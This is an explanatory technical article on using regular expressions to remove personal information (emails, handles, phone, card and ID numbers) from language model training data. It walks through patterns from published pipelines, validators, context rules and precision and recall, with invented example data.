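# Regex-based removal of personal information from language model training data, and its limits

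## What pattern-based filtering is and why it is applied to training corpora

Pattern-based filtering is a way of removing personal information from text before a developer trains a language model on it. A program searches the text for strings with a recognisable form, such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, and deletes them or replaces them with neutral text. The developer describes each form with a regular expression (regex, or pattern), a formula that defines a set of character strings. Personal information is any information that identifies a person or can be linked to one, which includes far more than a regex can describe. Masking a few kinds of string falls well short of anonymisation in the legal sense, which requires that nobody can reasonably identify the person.

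### Training corpora and the strings models retain

A training corpus is the text a language model learns from, such as scraped web pages, code, academic papers, books, forum posts and sometimes the conversations people have with AI products. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measured ten corpora. C4, a filtered scrape of the web used to train the model T5, holds 365 million documents. A larger related corpus, mC4-en, holds 3.9 billion documents and 2.7 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). Nobody reads a corpus of that size in full, and *Dolma* (2024), which describes a corpus of three trillion tokens, reports that its developers could not fully inspect it.

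A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. It mostly learns general regularities of language, but it also retains some strings exactly, which researchers call memorisation. A prompt that recreates the text around a memorised string can make the model output it, which is called extraction. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) prompted models with the text that preceded email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in the training corpus. The largest model reproduced about one in seven of them exactly.

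A card number or email address is a risk because anyone who has it can use it, for example to try to spend the owner's money or to contact them. In *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) list identity theft, scams and financial loss among the harms. They add that people with stalkers and victims of domestic abuse need to be able to remove information that could be used to find them.

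Chatbots sometimes give out people's contact details. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), a reporter describes how the chatbot produced two pieces of contact information, both out of date. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, reports that the doctoral student Yael Eiger and two collaborators there study how people can use chatbots to find personal information. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes the case of Fernando, a Spanish engineer. Between August and October 2026, he received at least eight calls and messages meant for pharmacies, shops and a restaurant, mostly after Google's Gemini had listed his private number as theirs.

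Fernando's case shows the harm, but the cause is uncertain. One researcher thought the number might have appeared on commercial pages in the training data. Another thought the models might have made it up, and Google also raised that possibility. Filtering the training corpus would have helped only if the first explanation is right. It also doesn't help when a chatbot looks up a number on the live web.

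### Scraped pages and user conversations

Scraped text was published by somebody, though not always by the person it concerns. Many of the contact details in it don't belong to private individuals. Elazar and colleagues point out that government organisations have email addresses and phone numbers too. Chatbot conversations are different, and many AI companies say they train on them, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026). Contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses, according to Smith's *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (2025).

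A company that runs a chatbot often knows whose text it is handling, unlike a company that scrapes the web, so it can search for the account holder's name as an exact string. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls this a known-entity rule. In the paper's tests on résumés, the rule caught every mention of the résumé's owner, but it does not catch mentions of other people.

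Forum posts sit somewhere between the two, being public but conversational. The following invented message could come from a forum or from a chat log, and it contains most of the difficulties that a filter meets:

> I'm Dana Whitlock, the only vet in Harlow Creek. Mail dana_whitlock@example.org or dana [at] example.org, ring (415) 555-0124 or +44 20 7946 0958, card 4111 1111 1111 1111, order 2147483647, @danawhit on the forum.

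### Reading a pattern

A short regex for US social security numbers looks like this:

`\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}`

In the pattern `\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}`, `\d` matches any single digit, the number in braces is how many digits must appear in a row, and each hyphen matches itself. A program searches the text for every string that fits the pattern, so it finds 123-45-6789 but misses 123 45 6789, which has spaces instead of hyphens.

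The formula doesn't encode what the digits mean, so it matches a part number written 123-45-6789 as well as a social security number. It also matches the middle of the longer string 4123-45-67890, because it doesn't require the number to begin and end where the match does. The full pattern that Subramani and colleagues used to search C4 in 2023 also accepted nine digits with no hyphens, a format that matches many product codes.

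### The filter as a chain of four steps

A working filter therefore includes more than patterns. The phone detector in R&R ("regexes and rules"), a suite that Subramani, Ghate and Diab built in 2026, is a typical example.

Pattern-based filtering flags any text that fits a pattern, and each flagged string is called a match, whether or not it is personal information. R&R's pattern for US and Canadian phone numbers matches ten digits in groups of three, three and four, with optional brackets, dots, hyphens or spaces, unless an eleventh digit follows.

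The program then checks each match in two ways. A validator tests the match itself. R&R discards phone numbers whose area code starts with 0 or 1 or does not exist, validates the next three digits, and drops dummies such as 1234567890. A validator can check card numbers by arithmetic alone, since the last digit is a checksum computed from the others. A context rule tests the words around the match. R&R rejects a match if "isbn", "patent", "tracking" or one of about twenty similar terms occurs in the 20 characters before it. It also requires at least a tenth of the preceding 50 characters to be letters, which excludes matches in long runs of bare numbers.

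Third, the program replaces each match that passed the checks with a placeholder, which is a token or dummy value. In Dolma's web documents, the placeholder is a token that names the type of information removed, but the pipeline drops any document with six or more matches. For Reddit posts, which are often short, Dolma's developers deleted any post with a match instead of masking it.

The last step is an audit, in which people read a sample of matches in their original context and count how many the filter identified correctly. Subramani, Ghate and Diab labelled 1,750 matches themselves to avoid exposing the personal information to hired annotators. People also use audits to find new rules to write. Theirs found ten-digit strings that only looked like phone numbers, such as 2147483647, which is Dana's order number and the largest value a signed 32-bit integer can hold. It resembles a phone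 number because it begins with 214, a Dallas area code.

### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a filter does. Precision is the share of matches that really are the personal information they are taken for, and recall is the share of the personal information in the text that the filter finds. Suppose a filter uses the single pattern `\d{3}-\d{3}-\d{4}` to look for phone numbers in these ten lines:

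```
 1  My number is 415-555-0123.
 2  Part 800-200-3000 is out of stock.
 3  My cell is 415 555 0188.
 4  We open at nine.
 5  Ana's new number: 212-555-0147.
 6  Text Leo on 617.555.0162.
 7  The invoice came to 1,284 dollars.
 8  Leave Sam a message at 617-555-0119.
 9  The meeting moved to Tuesday.
10  Reach Priya at (312) 555-0175.
```

The pattern matches lines 1, 2, 5 and 8. Three of those four matches are phone numbers and one is a part number, so precision is 3/4, or 75%. The text contains six phone numbers, on lines 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and the filter found three of them, so recall is 3/6, or 50%.

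Most changes to a filter either catch more personal information along with more false matches, or reduce both. Allowing spaces, dots and brackets would match lines 3, 6 and 10, but on a real corpus it would also match more part numbers. A context rule that rejects matches near the word "ticket" excludes ticket numbers, but it also misses the phone number of anyone who writes "call me about my ticket". The experiments in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) used only phone numbers that began with a plus sign and a country code, which substantially cut the false matches. On Dana's message, that rule would catch the London number and miss the Californian one.

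Recall is also harder to estimate than precision. An auditor can estimate precision by reading a few hundred matches, but estimating recall means searching for missed items in the text that the filter did not flag, which is nearly all of a web corpus. Elazar and colleagues' pattern found 7.7 million email addresses in C4, or about 21 for every thousand documents. An auditor who read a thousand random documents might therefore find twenty addresses that the filter caught and none that it missed. Elazar and colleagues say that recall is hard to estimate for this reason, and the audits of C4 and of R&R report only precision, which can be high even when a filter misses a great deal.

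### Which personal information the patterns aim at

Legal definitions of personal information vary by country. In 2023, Subramani and colleagues drew on several of them to sort personal information into six classes.

| Class | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Birth-centred | Characteristics true of a person at birth, mostly hard or impossible to change | Nationality, gender, caste |
| Society-centred | Characteristics that develop during life and carry a designated status in many countries | Immunisation status |
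| Social-based | Membership of social groups | A softball team, a university |
| Character-based | Sequences of letters and numbers that often identify one person or a few | Card number, email address |
| Records-based | Persistent documents that are not generally available | Health or financial records |
| Situation-based | Details tied to one context or point in time | Date, GPS location |

They also set out four levels of risk. Information is low risk if it applies to a large group of people, and medium risk if it applies to a small group without singling anyone out or revealing anything sensitive. It is high risk if it identifies one individual or reveals something sensitive about a small group. It is extreme risk if it both identifies one person and reveals something sensitive about them.

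Filters target the character-based class because its strings tend to identify a single person and rarely change, so a leaked one stays useful for years. Most of these strings also follow published conventions that a developer can write as a formula, which is not true of a caste or a health record. Even within the class, some items are hard to match with patterns. Subramani and colleagues included names in the class but could not write a usable pattern for names or US bank account numbers without many false matches. On 100 synthetic résumés, Yashwant and colleagues' patterns caught every email address and phone number but none of the 100 referees' names.

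Dana's message has the same gap. Patterns might catch the addresses, the phone numbers, the card number and the handle. But "the only vet in Harlow Creek" has no digits or @ sign for a pattern to match, and it is at the high level of risk because it identifies one person.

### Why developers use patterns at this scale

Trained detectors, machine-learning models that label personal information from its context, can find names. The best-known tool that uses one is Presidio, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, which combines patterns for structured strings with a language-processing model for names (*Hardening x402*, 2026). Developers of large corpora have mostly not used it because it is slow. Dolma's team called model-based detectors impractical at its scale and accepted some loss of accuracy for a large gain in speed. Subramani, Ghate and Diab call such tools "infeasibly slow" on pretraining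 corpora.

Elazar and colleagues used regexes to scan all of C4 for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in about 25 minutes, on a rented machine with 224 processors, for an estimated $3.90. Yashwant and colleagues timed a regex design and Presidio on résumés averaging 523 characters. The median time was 0.20 milliseconds for the regex design and 37.59 milliseconds for Presidio, nearly 190 times as long.

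How practical Presidio is depends on the size of the job. If it took as long per character on C4 as on the résumés, one pass would occupy Elazar and colleagues' machine for about three days and cost about $700, compared with a few dollars for the regex design. (The same scaling predicts 24 minutes for the regex design, close to the 25 that they measured for their own patterns, so the estimate is probably about right.) A pass over mC4-en would take roughly eight weeks and cost roughly $12,000, and a developer who changed a rule would have to pay again. A company that trains frontier models could afford that. Detectors are also becoming more efficient. Yashwant and colleagues cut the median time to 13.48 milliseconds by keeping only the name-finding part of the model, and OpenAI (2026) describes its own trained detector, Privacy Filter, as compact and low in overhead. By the same scaling, a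 Presidio pass over three million user conversations, each about as long as a C4 document, would cost about six dollars.

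## Matching email addresses and user handles

Email addresses are among the easiest strings to describe with a regex, because nearly all of them have an @ sign in the middle and a dot somewhere after it. The crudest workable pattern is `\S+@\S+`, where `\S` matches any character except whitespace and `+` means one or more of them. In Dana's message, it matches `dana_whitlock@example.org`. If Dana had written `(dana@example.org),` the pattern would also have matched the parentheses and comma.

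### Building an email pattern

Most email patterns are stricter and describe the parts of an address in order:

`[A-Za-z0-9._%+-]+@[A-Za-z0-9.-]+\.[A-Za-z]{2,}`

Square brackets list the characters that may appear at a position. The pattern has five parts.

| Part | Pattern | Admits | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local part | `[A-Za-z0-9._%+-]+` | Unaccented letters, digits and five symbols | é, spaces, apostrophes |
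| @ sign | `@` | The sign itself | "[at]" and other spellings |
| Domain | `[A-Za-z0-9.-]+` | Letters, digits, dots and hyphens | Underscores, domains in other scripts |
| Dot | `\.` | A dot (without the backslash, a dot in a regex matches any character) | "(dot)" |
| Ending | `[A-Za-z]{2,}` | Two or more letters, such as org or uk | Digits |

Comet makes software that logs the inputs and outputs of applications built on language models. Its documentation on masking those logs gives a nearly identical pattern, with `\b` added at each end to require a word boundary (the edge of a run of letters, digits and underscores). Comet also writes the ending as `[A-Z|a-z]{2,}`, presumably intending the bar to mean "or", but inside square brackets a bar is a literal character. If a log contains the table row `dana@example.org|Harlow`, the match continues past the bar and the filter deletes "Harlow" too.

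A condition at the end of a pattern can also make it miss whole addresses. *Pattern-Based Anonymization Rules*, a guide from the data-management company Cloudera, includes a pattern that allows two to six letters after the last dot and rejects a match if the next character is a letter, a digit or one of a few symbols. The pattern therefore misses every address that ends in .technology. Because the full stop is one of those symbols, it also misses any address followed by a full stop at the end of a sentence.

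### The patterns in WIMBD, SantaCoder and R&R

WIMBD, the toolkit that counted 7.7 million email addresses in C4, uses a regex close to the crude pattern. The local part can be any run of characters other than whitespace and @, and the domain also excludes a few punctuation marks. Whitespace must follow the domain, with at most one punctuation mark in between, so the regex misses an address at the very end of a document. WIMBD then discards matches whose local part is a lone bracket or whose domain has no dot. This broad approach catches unusual addresses, but it also catches `remirror/ui@0.7.3`, a software package followed by its version number.

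The pattern that Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) published in *SantaCoder*, a report on small models for writing code, sets conditions on the text around the address. Here it is with notes on the right:

```
(?<= ^ | [\b\s@,?!;:)('".\p{Han}<] )   what may come just before
( [^\b\s@?!;,:)('"<]+                  local part
  @
  [^\b\s@!?;,/]* [^\b\s@?!;,/:)('">.]  domain
  \. \p{L} \w{1,} )                    dot and ending
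(?= $ | [\b\s@,?!;:)('".\p{Han}>] )    what may come just after
```

A `^` at the start of a bracketed list means "anything except these". The local part therefore admits accents, capitals and underscores without naming them. `\p{L}` is a letter in any script, and since the ending must start with one, the pattern ignores `remirror/ui@0.7.3`. (Inside square brackets `\b` means a backspace character, so it doesn't act as a word boundary here.)

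The first and last lines test the neighbouring characters without including them in the match. Neither line's list of accepted characters includes a square bracket. Markdown, the plain-text formatting that many web pages and most chatbots use, writes a clickable address as `[dana@example.org](mailto:dana@example.org)`. The SantaCoder pattern misses the first copy, because a square bracket follows it, and matches the second. The filtered text would still show the address, but the link behind it would be gone.

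`\p{Han}` matches any Chinese character. It is in the lists because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so an address can directly touch the text on either side. But the local part can also contain Chinese characters. A search starts matching at the earliest position it can, so the match begins at the last space or listed punctuation mark and includes the Chinese words before the address. The end of the match extends into the words after the address in the same way. The filter therefore removes part of the sentence along with the address.

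Developers copy these patterns from one another, so gaps like these spread. BigCode, the collaboration behind SantaCoder, credits an earlier project, BigScience, for the email pattern in its code library, *pii-lib*. GitLab follows the SantaCoder approach for its own training data, according to its *Redact PII during data preprocessing*. Subramani and colleagues note that Dolma incorporated WIMBD's detectors.

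R&R, which revises WIMBD, describes the structure of an address in more detail. It requires the domain to be a chain of labels joined by dots, each beginning and ending with a letter or digit. It also accepts two rare forms, a local part in quotation marks and a numeric address in square brackets in place of the domain. R&R allows a narrower range of characters in the local part than WIMBD, which allows everything except whitespace and the @ sign, although Subramani and colleagues say that R&R's range is wider.

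After a match, R&R checks that there is text on both sides of the @ and that the domain contains a dot but doesn't start or end with one. These rules add almost nothing for an ordinary address, because the pattern already guarantees them. They would reject more matches behind a loose pattern like WIMBD's. None of them checks the domain's ending, so `ui@0.7.3` passes. R&R rejects phone numbers near "isbn" or "tracking" but has no similar context rule for email addresses.

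The R&R paper prints its pattern with a local part that begins `[a-z0-9]+`, which excludes underscores and capitals. On dana_whitlock@example.org, the printed pattern matches only whitlock@example.org and leaves "dana_" in the text. The code that produced the results probably accepts more characters, because 99% of R&R's correct matches in the audit covered exactly the right span, which would be surprising if the code cut addresses at every underscore and hyphen. Long patterns lose characters easily in typesetting, so a developer should copy them from released code and test them on a few awkward addresses first.

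### Addresses that patterns miss or cut short

When a pattern matches only part of an address and leaves "dana_" behind, the placeholder shows that an address was there and the remainder gives part of the name. Capitals cause the same problem in any pattern that lists only lower-case letters, unless the program ignores case. On Dana_Whitlock@example.org, Cloudera's character list would match from the "h" onwards and leave "Dana_W".

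Adding a word boundary to a pattern can make it miss an address it would otherwise partly match. In jürgen@example.org, the five-part pattern above matches rgen@example.org. With `\b` at the front, as in Comet's version, the pattern finds nothing, because "ü" and "r" are both letters and a match can't start between them.

Many people write their email addresses in forms such as "dana [at] example.org" to keep programs from collecting them. The Python library scrubadub, which removes personal information, accepts "at" with a space on either side in place of the @, and "dot" in place of the period. It finds "dana at example dot org" but misses "dana [at] example.org" because of the brackets around "at".

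The extension also makes scrubadub's pattern match parts of ordinary sentences. The pattern requires a dot after the first word of the domain, but the match doesn't have to include that dot, so the full stop at the end of a sentence satisfies this requirement. In "We met at noon.", it matches "met at noon" as an email address. Across a large corpus, this would remove text from a great many sentences.

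A separate pattern for "[at]" and "(at)" is safer, because bracketed forms are rare in ordinary prose. It would catch Dana's second address but miss "dana(a)example.org" and "dana@exampleREMOVETHIS.org". An ordinary email pattern would match the last of these, but with the wrong domain. Any fixed list of spellings will be incomplete, because people choose spellings to evade programs. Trained detectors depend less on a particular spelling.

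Addresses also break across lines, especially in text extracted from PDF files. None of the patterns for ordinary addresses matches across a line break. If "dana_whit-" ends one line and "lock@example.org" begins the next, they match only "lock@example.org". If the break comes right after the @, they match nothing.

Some web pages write the @ sign as its HTML code, as in `dana&#64;example.org`, and the browser converts it for display. Tools that extract text from web pages usually convert it too, but a corpus of source code keeps it as written, and every pattern above misses it. Other sites store a scrambled address that a script decodes in the reader's browser. A crawler that doesn't run the script collects only the scrambled string or a stand-in such as "[email protected]". Missing these addresses matters less, because the plain address never enters the corpus.

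The table shows what each pattern matches when the text has a space on either side.

| Text | Five-part pattern | WIMBD | SantaCoder | R&R as printed | scrubadub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `dana_whitlock@example.org` | All | All | All | `whitlock@example.org` | All |
| `Dana@Example.org` | All | All | All | Nothing | All |
| `josé@example.org` | Nothing | All | All | Nothing | Nothing |
| `[dana@example.org]` | The address | Address and brackets | Nothing | The address | The address |
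| `dana [at] example.org` | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| `ui@0.7.3` (not an address) | Nothing | All | Nothing | All | All |

### Strings that only look like addresses

Requiring letters in the ending prevents matches with most version numbers, though not those like `tool@2.0.0.dev1`. Other false matches have the form of an email address. Programmers connect to the code-hosting site GitHub through git@github.com, which is the same for everybody and identifies nobody. The five-part pattern and SantaCoder's both match it. Cloudera's own demonstration of its email rule masks git@github.com in a file that records a software version. Posts on old internet newsgroups also carry identifiers made of random characters, an @ and a domain.

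A developer can put git@github.com on a list of exceptions, but not the newsgroup identifiers, because they are all different. Removing one does very little harm to a model, so most developers would accept that error. Such errors do more harm in source code, because a program that depends on a package may stop working when a placeholder replaces the package's name and version.

### User handles

A handle is the name a person uses on a forum or social network. The simplest pattern for one is `@\w+`, an @ followed by letters, digits or underscores. It matches @danawhit, but also the "@example" in dana_whitlock@example.org. The pattern `(?<!\w)@\w+` skips any @ that comes directly after a letter, digit or underscore, so it doesn't match the tail of an ordinary email address.

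The condition doesn't help where an @ begins a word for some other reason, which is common in code:

- In Python, `@property` is a decorator, an instruction that changes how the function below it behaves.
- In Java, `@Override` is an annotation, a note to the compiler.
- In JavaScript, `@angular/core` is the name of a package, and the pattern takes `@angular` from it.

A filter that replaced every decorator and annotation would damage a large share of the Python and Java in a corpus, and the model would learn from the damaged code. Skipping code files avoids this on scraped data. It works less well on chatbot conversations, where one message often contains both prose and code. Exempting a list of known decorators and annotations helps, but programmers constantly define new ones, and a real person may use one of the listed words as a handle.

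The rule is much safer on social media, where a word after an @ is nearly always a handle. Researchers who build corpora of tweets usually replace every handle with one shared token, such as @USER. The developers of the training corpus for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, also masked social media handles in its web-crawled part, under a separate label. The characters allowed in handles vary by site. Where dots are allowed, the pattern matches only "@dana" in @dana.whit and leaves ".whit" behind. On the network Mastodon, a full handle looks like @dana@example.social, and SantaCoder's pattern matches everything after the first @ as an email address.

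Without its @, a handle has no distinguishing format. If Dana had written "I'm danawhit on the forum", a pattern for the handle would have to match any run of letters, and so would match every word in the message. Patterns can match phrases such as "posted by" or a user's folder name in a file path like `/home/danawhit/`, but these cover only some of the places where usernames appear.

Ben Allal and colleagues left usernames, names and passwords out of their filter and deferred them to future work. BigCode later collected hand-labelled code files, which it shares on Hugging Face. The username labels have 74% precision and 86% recall, compared with 99% and 97% for email addresses, so usernames are hard to identify even for people reading the file. In chatbot conversations, a known-entity rule can still catch the account holder's username.

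### The order in which patterns run

When a filter replaces each pattern's matches before running the next pattern, the order of the patterns can change the result. If the simple handle pattern `@\w+` runs first on Dana's message, it turns dana_whitlock@example.org into `dana_whitlock[USER].org`. The email pattern then finds no @ to match, so Dana's full name stays in the text. If the email pattern runs first, it removes the whole address, and the handle pattern then matches only @danawhit.

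Email patterns should also run before phone patterns, because some people use their phone number as the local part of an address. If the phone pattern runs first on 4155550124@example.org, it leaves `[PHONE]@example.org`. The stricter handle pattern then matches "@example", since the character before the @ is now a bracket, producing `[PHONE][USER].org`. This removes the number but mislabels one email address as a phone number and a handle.

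Placeholders can match a later pattern. Ben Allal and colleagues replace each email address with five random characters followed by "@example.com", and the simple handle pattern would match the "@example" in each placeholder.

One solution is to run all the patterns on the original text and keep the longest match wherever two overlap before replacing anything. BigScience, the collaboration that trained BLOOM, used another in code from a hackathon. The rules in that code run in a fixed order and attach labels to pieces of text. A rule can test the words before and after a match, and can require that an earlier rule has given the text a particular label. A later rule can therefore correct an earlier label, for example by relabelling a string of digits if the word "order" comes before it. The developer can also set how many times each group of rules runs.

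With SantaCoder's email pattern first and the stricter handle pattern after it, the relevant parts of Dana's message become:

> Mail [EMAIL] or dana [at] example.org, [...] [USER] on the forum.

The second address is still there, and anyone who reads it can write to Dana.

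## Matching phone, card, social security and IP numbers

Phone, card and social security numbers have no distinctive character like the @ sign in an email address. They are often just digits, and training corpora contain many other strings of digits, such as timestamps, barcodes, order numbers and values in data files. In 2023, Subramani and colleagues ran a set of patterns over the Pile, a corpus of 211 million documents. The social security pattern matched 61 million strings, about one for every six people in the United States, and the card patterns matched 19 million, but nearly all of these matches were probably false positives.

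Validators and context rules therefore matter more for numbers than for email addresses. A validator's usefulness depends on how the issuer designed the numbers.

### Phone numbers in North America

The United States, Canada, Bermuda and much of the Caribbean share one system of ten-digit phone numbers. The Canadian Numbering Administrator's *North American Numbering Plan* gives the format as NXX-NXX-XXXX, where N is any digit from 2 to 9 and X is any digit. The first three digits are the area code, the next three are the central office code (or exchange), and the last four are the line number.

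R&R's pattern for these numbers has seven parts:

```
\s+                whitespace
\(? (\d{3}) \)?    area code, with or without brackets
[-. ]*             any number of hyphens, dots or spaces
(\d{3})            exchange
[-. ]?             at most one hyphen, dot or space
(\d{4})            line number
(?!\d)             no digit may follow
```

WIMBD's pattern lacks the last part, so it also matches the first ten digits of longer numbers. Neither pattern restricts the first digit of the area code or the exchange. R&R's validator does, and it also checks that the area code exists. NANPA, which administers the numbering plan, reported 481 area codes in service at the end of 2025 (*2025 Annual Report*, 2026). About 79% of three-digit strings are possible exchanges, because an exchange can't begin with 0 or 1 or end in 11. A random ten-digit string therefore passes both checks about 38% of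 the time (0.481 × 0.792). If the validator checked only the first digits of the area code and exchange, 64% would pass.

Real lookalikes aren't random, and the checks do better on some of them. Elazar and colleagues print an example of a false phone match from each of nine corpora. This is what R&R's rules would do with them:

| Corpus | String | What it is | Result under R&R's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
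| OpenWebText | 4012138149625 | Barcode number | No match, too many digits |
| C4 | 100103003249 | Property reference | No match, too many digits |
| The Stack | 15010872669 | Reference in a software change | No match, too many digits |
| OSCAR | 1633812509 | Timestamp | Rejected, area code begins with 1 |
| RedPajama | 1525458984 | Probably a timestamp | Rejected, area code begins with 1 |
| LAION-2B-en | 1311037210 | Property ID | Rejected, area code begins with 1 |
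| mC4-en | 3975217152 | Memory size in bytes | Rejected, 397 is not in service |
| peS2o | 2003521636 | Part of an ethics approval number | Rejected, 200 is not in service |
| The Pile | 2083899728 | Value of a variable | Passes as an Idaho number |

The rules exclude eight of the nine. They exclude the timestamps only because computers commonly record time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and that number will begin with 1 until May 2033. By late 2033, many timestamps will look like valid New Jersey phone numbers.

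The list of area codes also needs updating. NANPA put ten new codes into service in 2025, including 621 in Texas and 837 in California. A filter with a list from 2024 would discard a match that begins with 621 and leave the phone number in the text.

### The largest 32-bit integer

Dana's order number, 2147483647, passes every check above because 214 is the Dallas area code and 748 is a possible exchange. The number is common in source code because it is the largest signed 32-bit integer.

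The number 2147483647 also appears in text as a phone number, 214-748-3647. It is the largest value a signed 32-bit integer can hold, so a program that stores phone numbers in that format may replace every larger number with it, and most North American phone numbers are larger. New Electronics' *The most common telephone number in the world?* reports that at least 1,500 companies appeared online with this number, apparently for that reason. In The Daily WTF's *Confessions The Phone Number*, a developer describes an app that displayed it for several offices of a client in Dallas. Context rules can't help in these cases because the surrounding text is the same as for a real phone number.

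R&R handles 2147483647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, by listing that exact value as a dummy, along with 1234567890, 2345678910, 73737373 and 3141592653 (the first digits of π). Three of these five entries have no effect because they already fail as phone numbers. 1234567890 begins with 1, the exchange in 3141592653 begins with 1, and 73737373 has only eight digits. Listing exact values also doesn't exclude their neighbours, so 2147483646 would still pass as a Dallas number. The largest unsigned 32-bit integer, 4294967295, fails only because NANPA is holding area code 429 in reserve.

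### Context rules for phone numbers

WIMBD rejects a phone match if "ISBN", "DOI" (a label for identifiers of academic papers) or "#" occurs within 50 characters. R&R uses a shorter window of 20 characters but a longer list of 22 terms. Some come from publishing ("edition", "volume"), law ("appeal", "exhibit", "congress"), research funding ("grant", "award", "nsf") and commerce ("serial", "receipt", "tracking", "ticket"). The term "wo", with a space on each side, is probably included for international patent applications, whose numbers begin with WO.

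The spaces around "wo" suggest that R&R looks for the other terms anywhere in the text, including inside longer words. If so, and if it ignores capitals, it would miss the phone number in each of these lines:

- My cell # is 415-555-0124
- Ask for Grant: 415-555-0124
- Shipping: 415-555-0124 ("shipping" contains "pin")
- Claims department: 415-555-0124

The "#" term is the most worrying, because people often use the sign to mean "phone number". The audits of WIMBD and R&R did not measure how many real numbers these rules discard. A developer could reduce the loss by letting words such as "call", "cell" and "phone" override the list.

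Requiring whitespace at the start of the pattern also lowers recall. WIMBD and R&R both miss `Tel:415-555-0124`, a number in quotation marks, and a number that follows a comma in a spreadsheet file. WIMBD also misses +1-415-555-0124, while R&R has a second pattern for numbers with that prefix. Chatbot users who are asked for a phone number often reply with only the number. If the developer filters each message separately, no whitespace comes before the number and neither pattern matches it. Replacing `\s+` with `(?<!\d)`, which requires only that no digit comes before the number, would fix all of these cases except the +1 form, where it would match the ten digits but leave "+1-" behind.

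### Phone numbers in other countries and scripts

About one person in twenty lives in a country that uses the North American Numbering Plan for phone numbers. A regex for groups of three, three and four digits fails on most numbers outside that plan.

Dana's London number, +44 20 7946 0958, has groups of two, four and four digits after the country code, so R&R's pattern doesn't match it. The pattern also misses French numbers, which people usually write in pairs of digits, and Japanese mobile numbers, which have groups of three, four and four. Chinese mobile numbers have eleven digits, usually with no spaces. R&R's pattern doesn't match them because of the eleventh digit, while WIMBD's matches the first ten digits and leaves the last one in the text. If the number directly follows a Chinese character, as it often does, both patterns miss it because no whitespace precedes it.

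Indian mobile numbers have ten digits, so the pattern matches those written without spaces. The validator then discards many of them. For example, many Indian mobile numbers begin with 99, and NANPA lists every area code from 990 to 999 as reserved. The check that improves precision on American text therefore removes correct matches on Indian text.

A pattern that requires a plus sign and a country code works for every country. International numbers have at most 15 digits, so a reasonable version is:

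`\+\d(?:[ ().-]*\d){7,14}`

A pattern for international phone numbers matches a plus sign followed by 8 to 15 digits, with any spaces, brackets, dots or hyphens between them. But people writing for readers in their own country usually leave out the country code, so a filter needs that country's rules to match their numbers. Google's open-source library libphonenumber has rules for most countries, but the program using it has to specify which country to assume. The language of a page is a weak guide to the country, since Spanish, for example, is an official language in about twenty countries. Each country's pattern also adds false matches.

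Arabic, Persian, Hindi and several other languages have their own digits, and Chinese and Japanese text sometimes uses full-width versions of 0 to 9. `\d` matches these by default in Python but not in JavaScript. `[0-9]` always matches only the ordinary digits, and the 2023 patterns for cards, IP addresses and bank accounts all use it. Even where `\d` works, a validator whose list contains "415" won't match "٤١٥". The simplest solution is to convert every digit to 0–9 before running any pattern. Standard Unicode normalisation converts the full-width digits but not the Arabic or Hindi ones, which need a separate step.

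### Card numbers and the Luhn checksum

The first digits of a card number show which network issued it. Subramani and colleagues therefore used a separate pattern for each network in 2023. Here are two of them, with the Mastercard one simplified:

```
Visa         4[0-9]{12}(?:[0-9]{3})?     4, then 12 or 15 more digits
Mastercard   5[1-5][0-9]{14}             51 to 55, then 14 more digits
             and 2221 to 2720, then 12 more digits
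```

None of their card patterns allows spaces or hyphens, so they miss Dana's card number as printed on the card, 4111 1111 1111 1111. The pattern `4\d{3}(?:[ -]?\d{4}){3}` would find it with or without separators.

The patterns also match regardless of the neighbouring characters, and the Visa pattern accepts 13 digits, a length that Visa has largely abandoned. Barcodes on German products have 13 digits and begin with 400 to 440, so the Visa pattern matches all of them. For example, WIMBD would flag the first ten digits of the barcode in the table above, 4012138149625, as a phone number, and the Visa pattern would flag the whole barcode as a card.

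The last digit of a card number is a checksum, which a program verifies with the Luhn algorithm. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10. For Dana's card:

```
Digits        4 1 1 1   1 1 1 1   1 1 1 1   1 1 1 1
Multiply by   2 1 2 1   2 1 2 1   2 1 2 1   2 1 2 1
Result        8 1 2 1   2 1 2 1   2 1 2 1   2 1 2 1

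Total         12 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 30
```

The total is 30, a multiple of 10, so the number passes, but changing any single digit would make it fail. Payment companies use this number for testing, so it belongs to nobody. The German barcode has a total of 54, so it fails.

The Luhn check passes one in ten random 16-digit strings, because for any first 15 digits exactly one final digit makes the Luhn total a multiple of 10. Of all 16-digit strings, 10% begin with Visa's 4 and another 10% begin with Mastercard's 51 to 55 or 2221 to 2720. A filter that requires both a valid prefix and a valid checksum therefore still matches about 2% of random 16-digit strings (0.20 × 0.10).

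Adding patterns for smaller card networks can raise that share considerably. The 2023 set includes one for Korean domestic cards that accepts any 16 digits beginning with 9, which alone would raise the share from 2% to 3%.

Card patterns should run before phone patterns. If Dana's card number is written without spaces and WIMBD's phone pattern runs first, it replaces the first ten digits and leaves six, which are too few for any card pattern to match.

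### Why a good validator can still leave mostly false matches

A check that removes 98% of lookalikes sounds strong, but its precision depends on how many lookalikes there are for each real number. If the filter finds every real number, then:

```
                        real numbers
precision = ---------------------------------------
            real numbers + lookalikes × pass rate
```

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 real card numbers and 100 million other 16-digit strings. If the filter matches 2% of the other strings, it produces 2 million false matches. Precision is then 10,000 / 2,010,000, or about 0.5%, so about 199 of every 200 matches are false. Without the Luhn check, precision would be about 0.05%. To reach 50% precision, the filter could match only one in 10,000 of the other strings.

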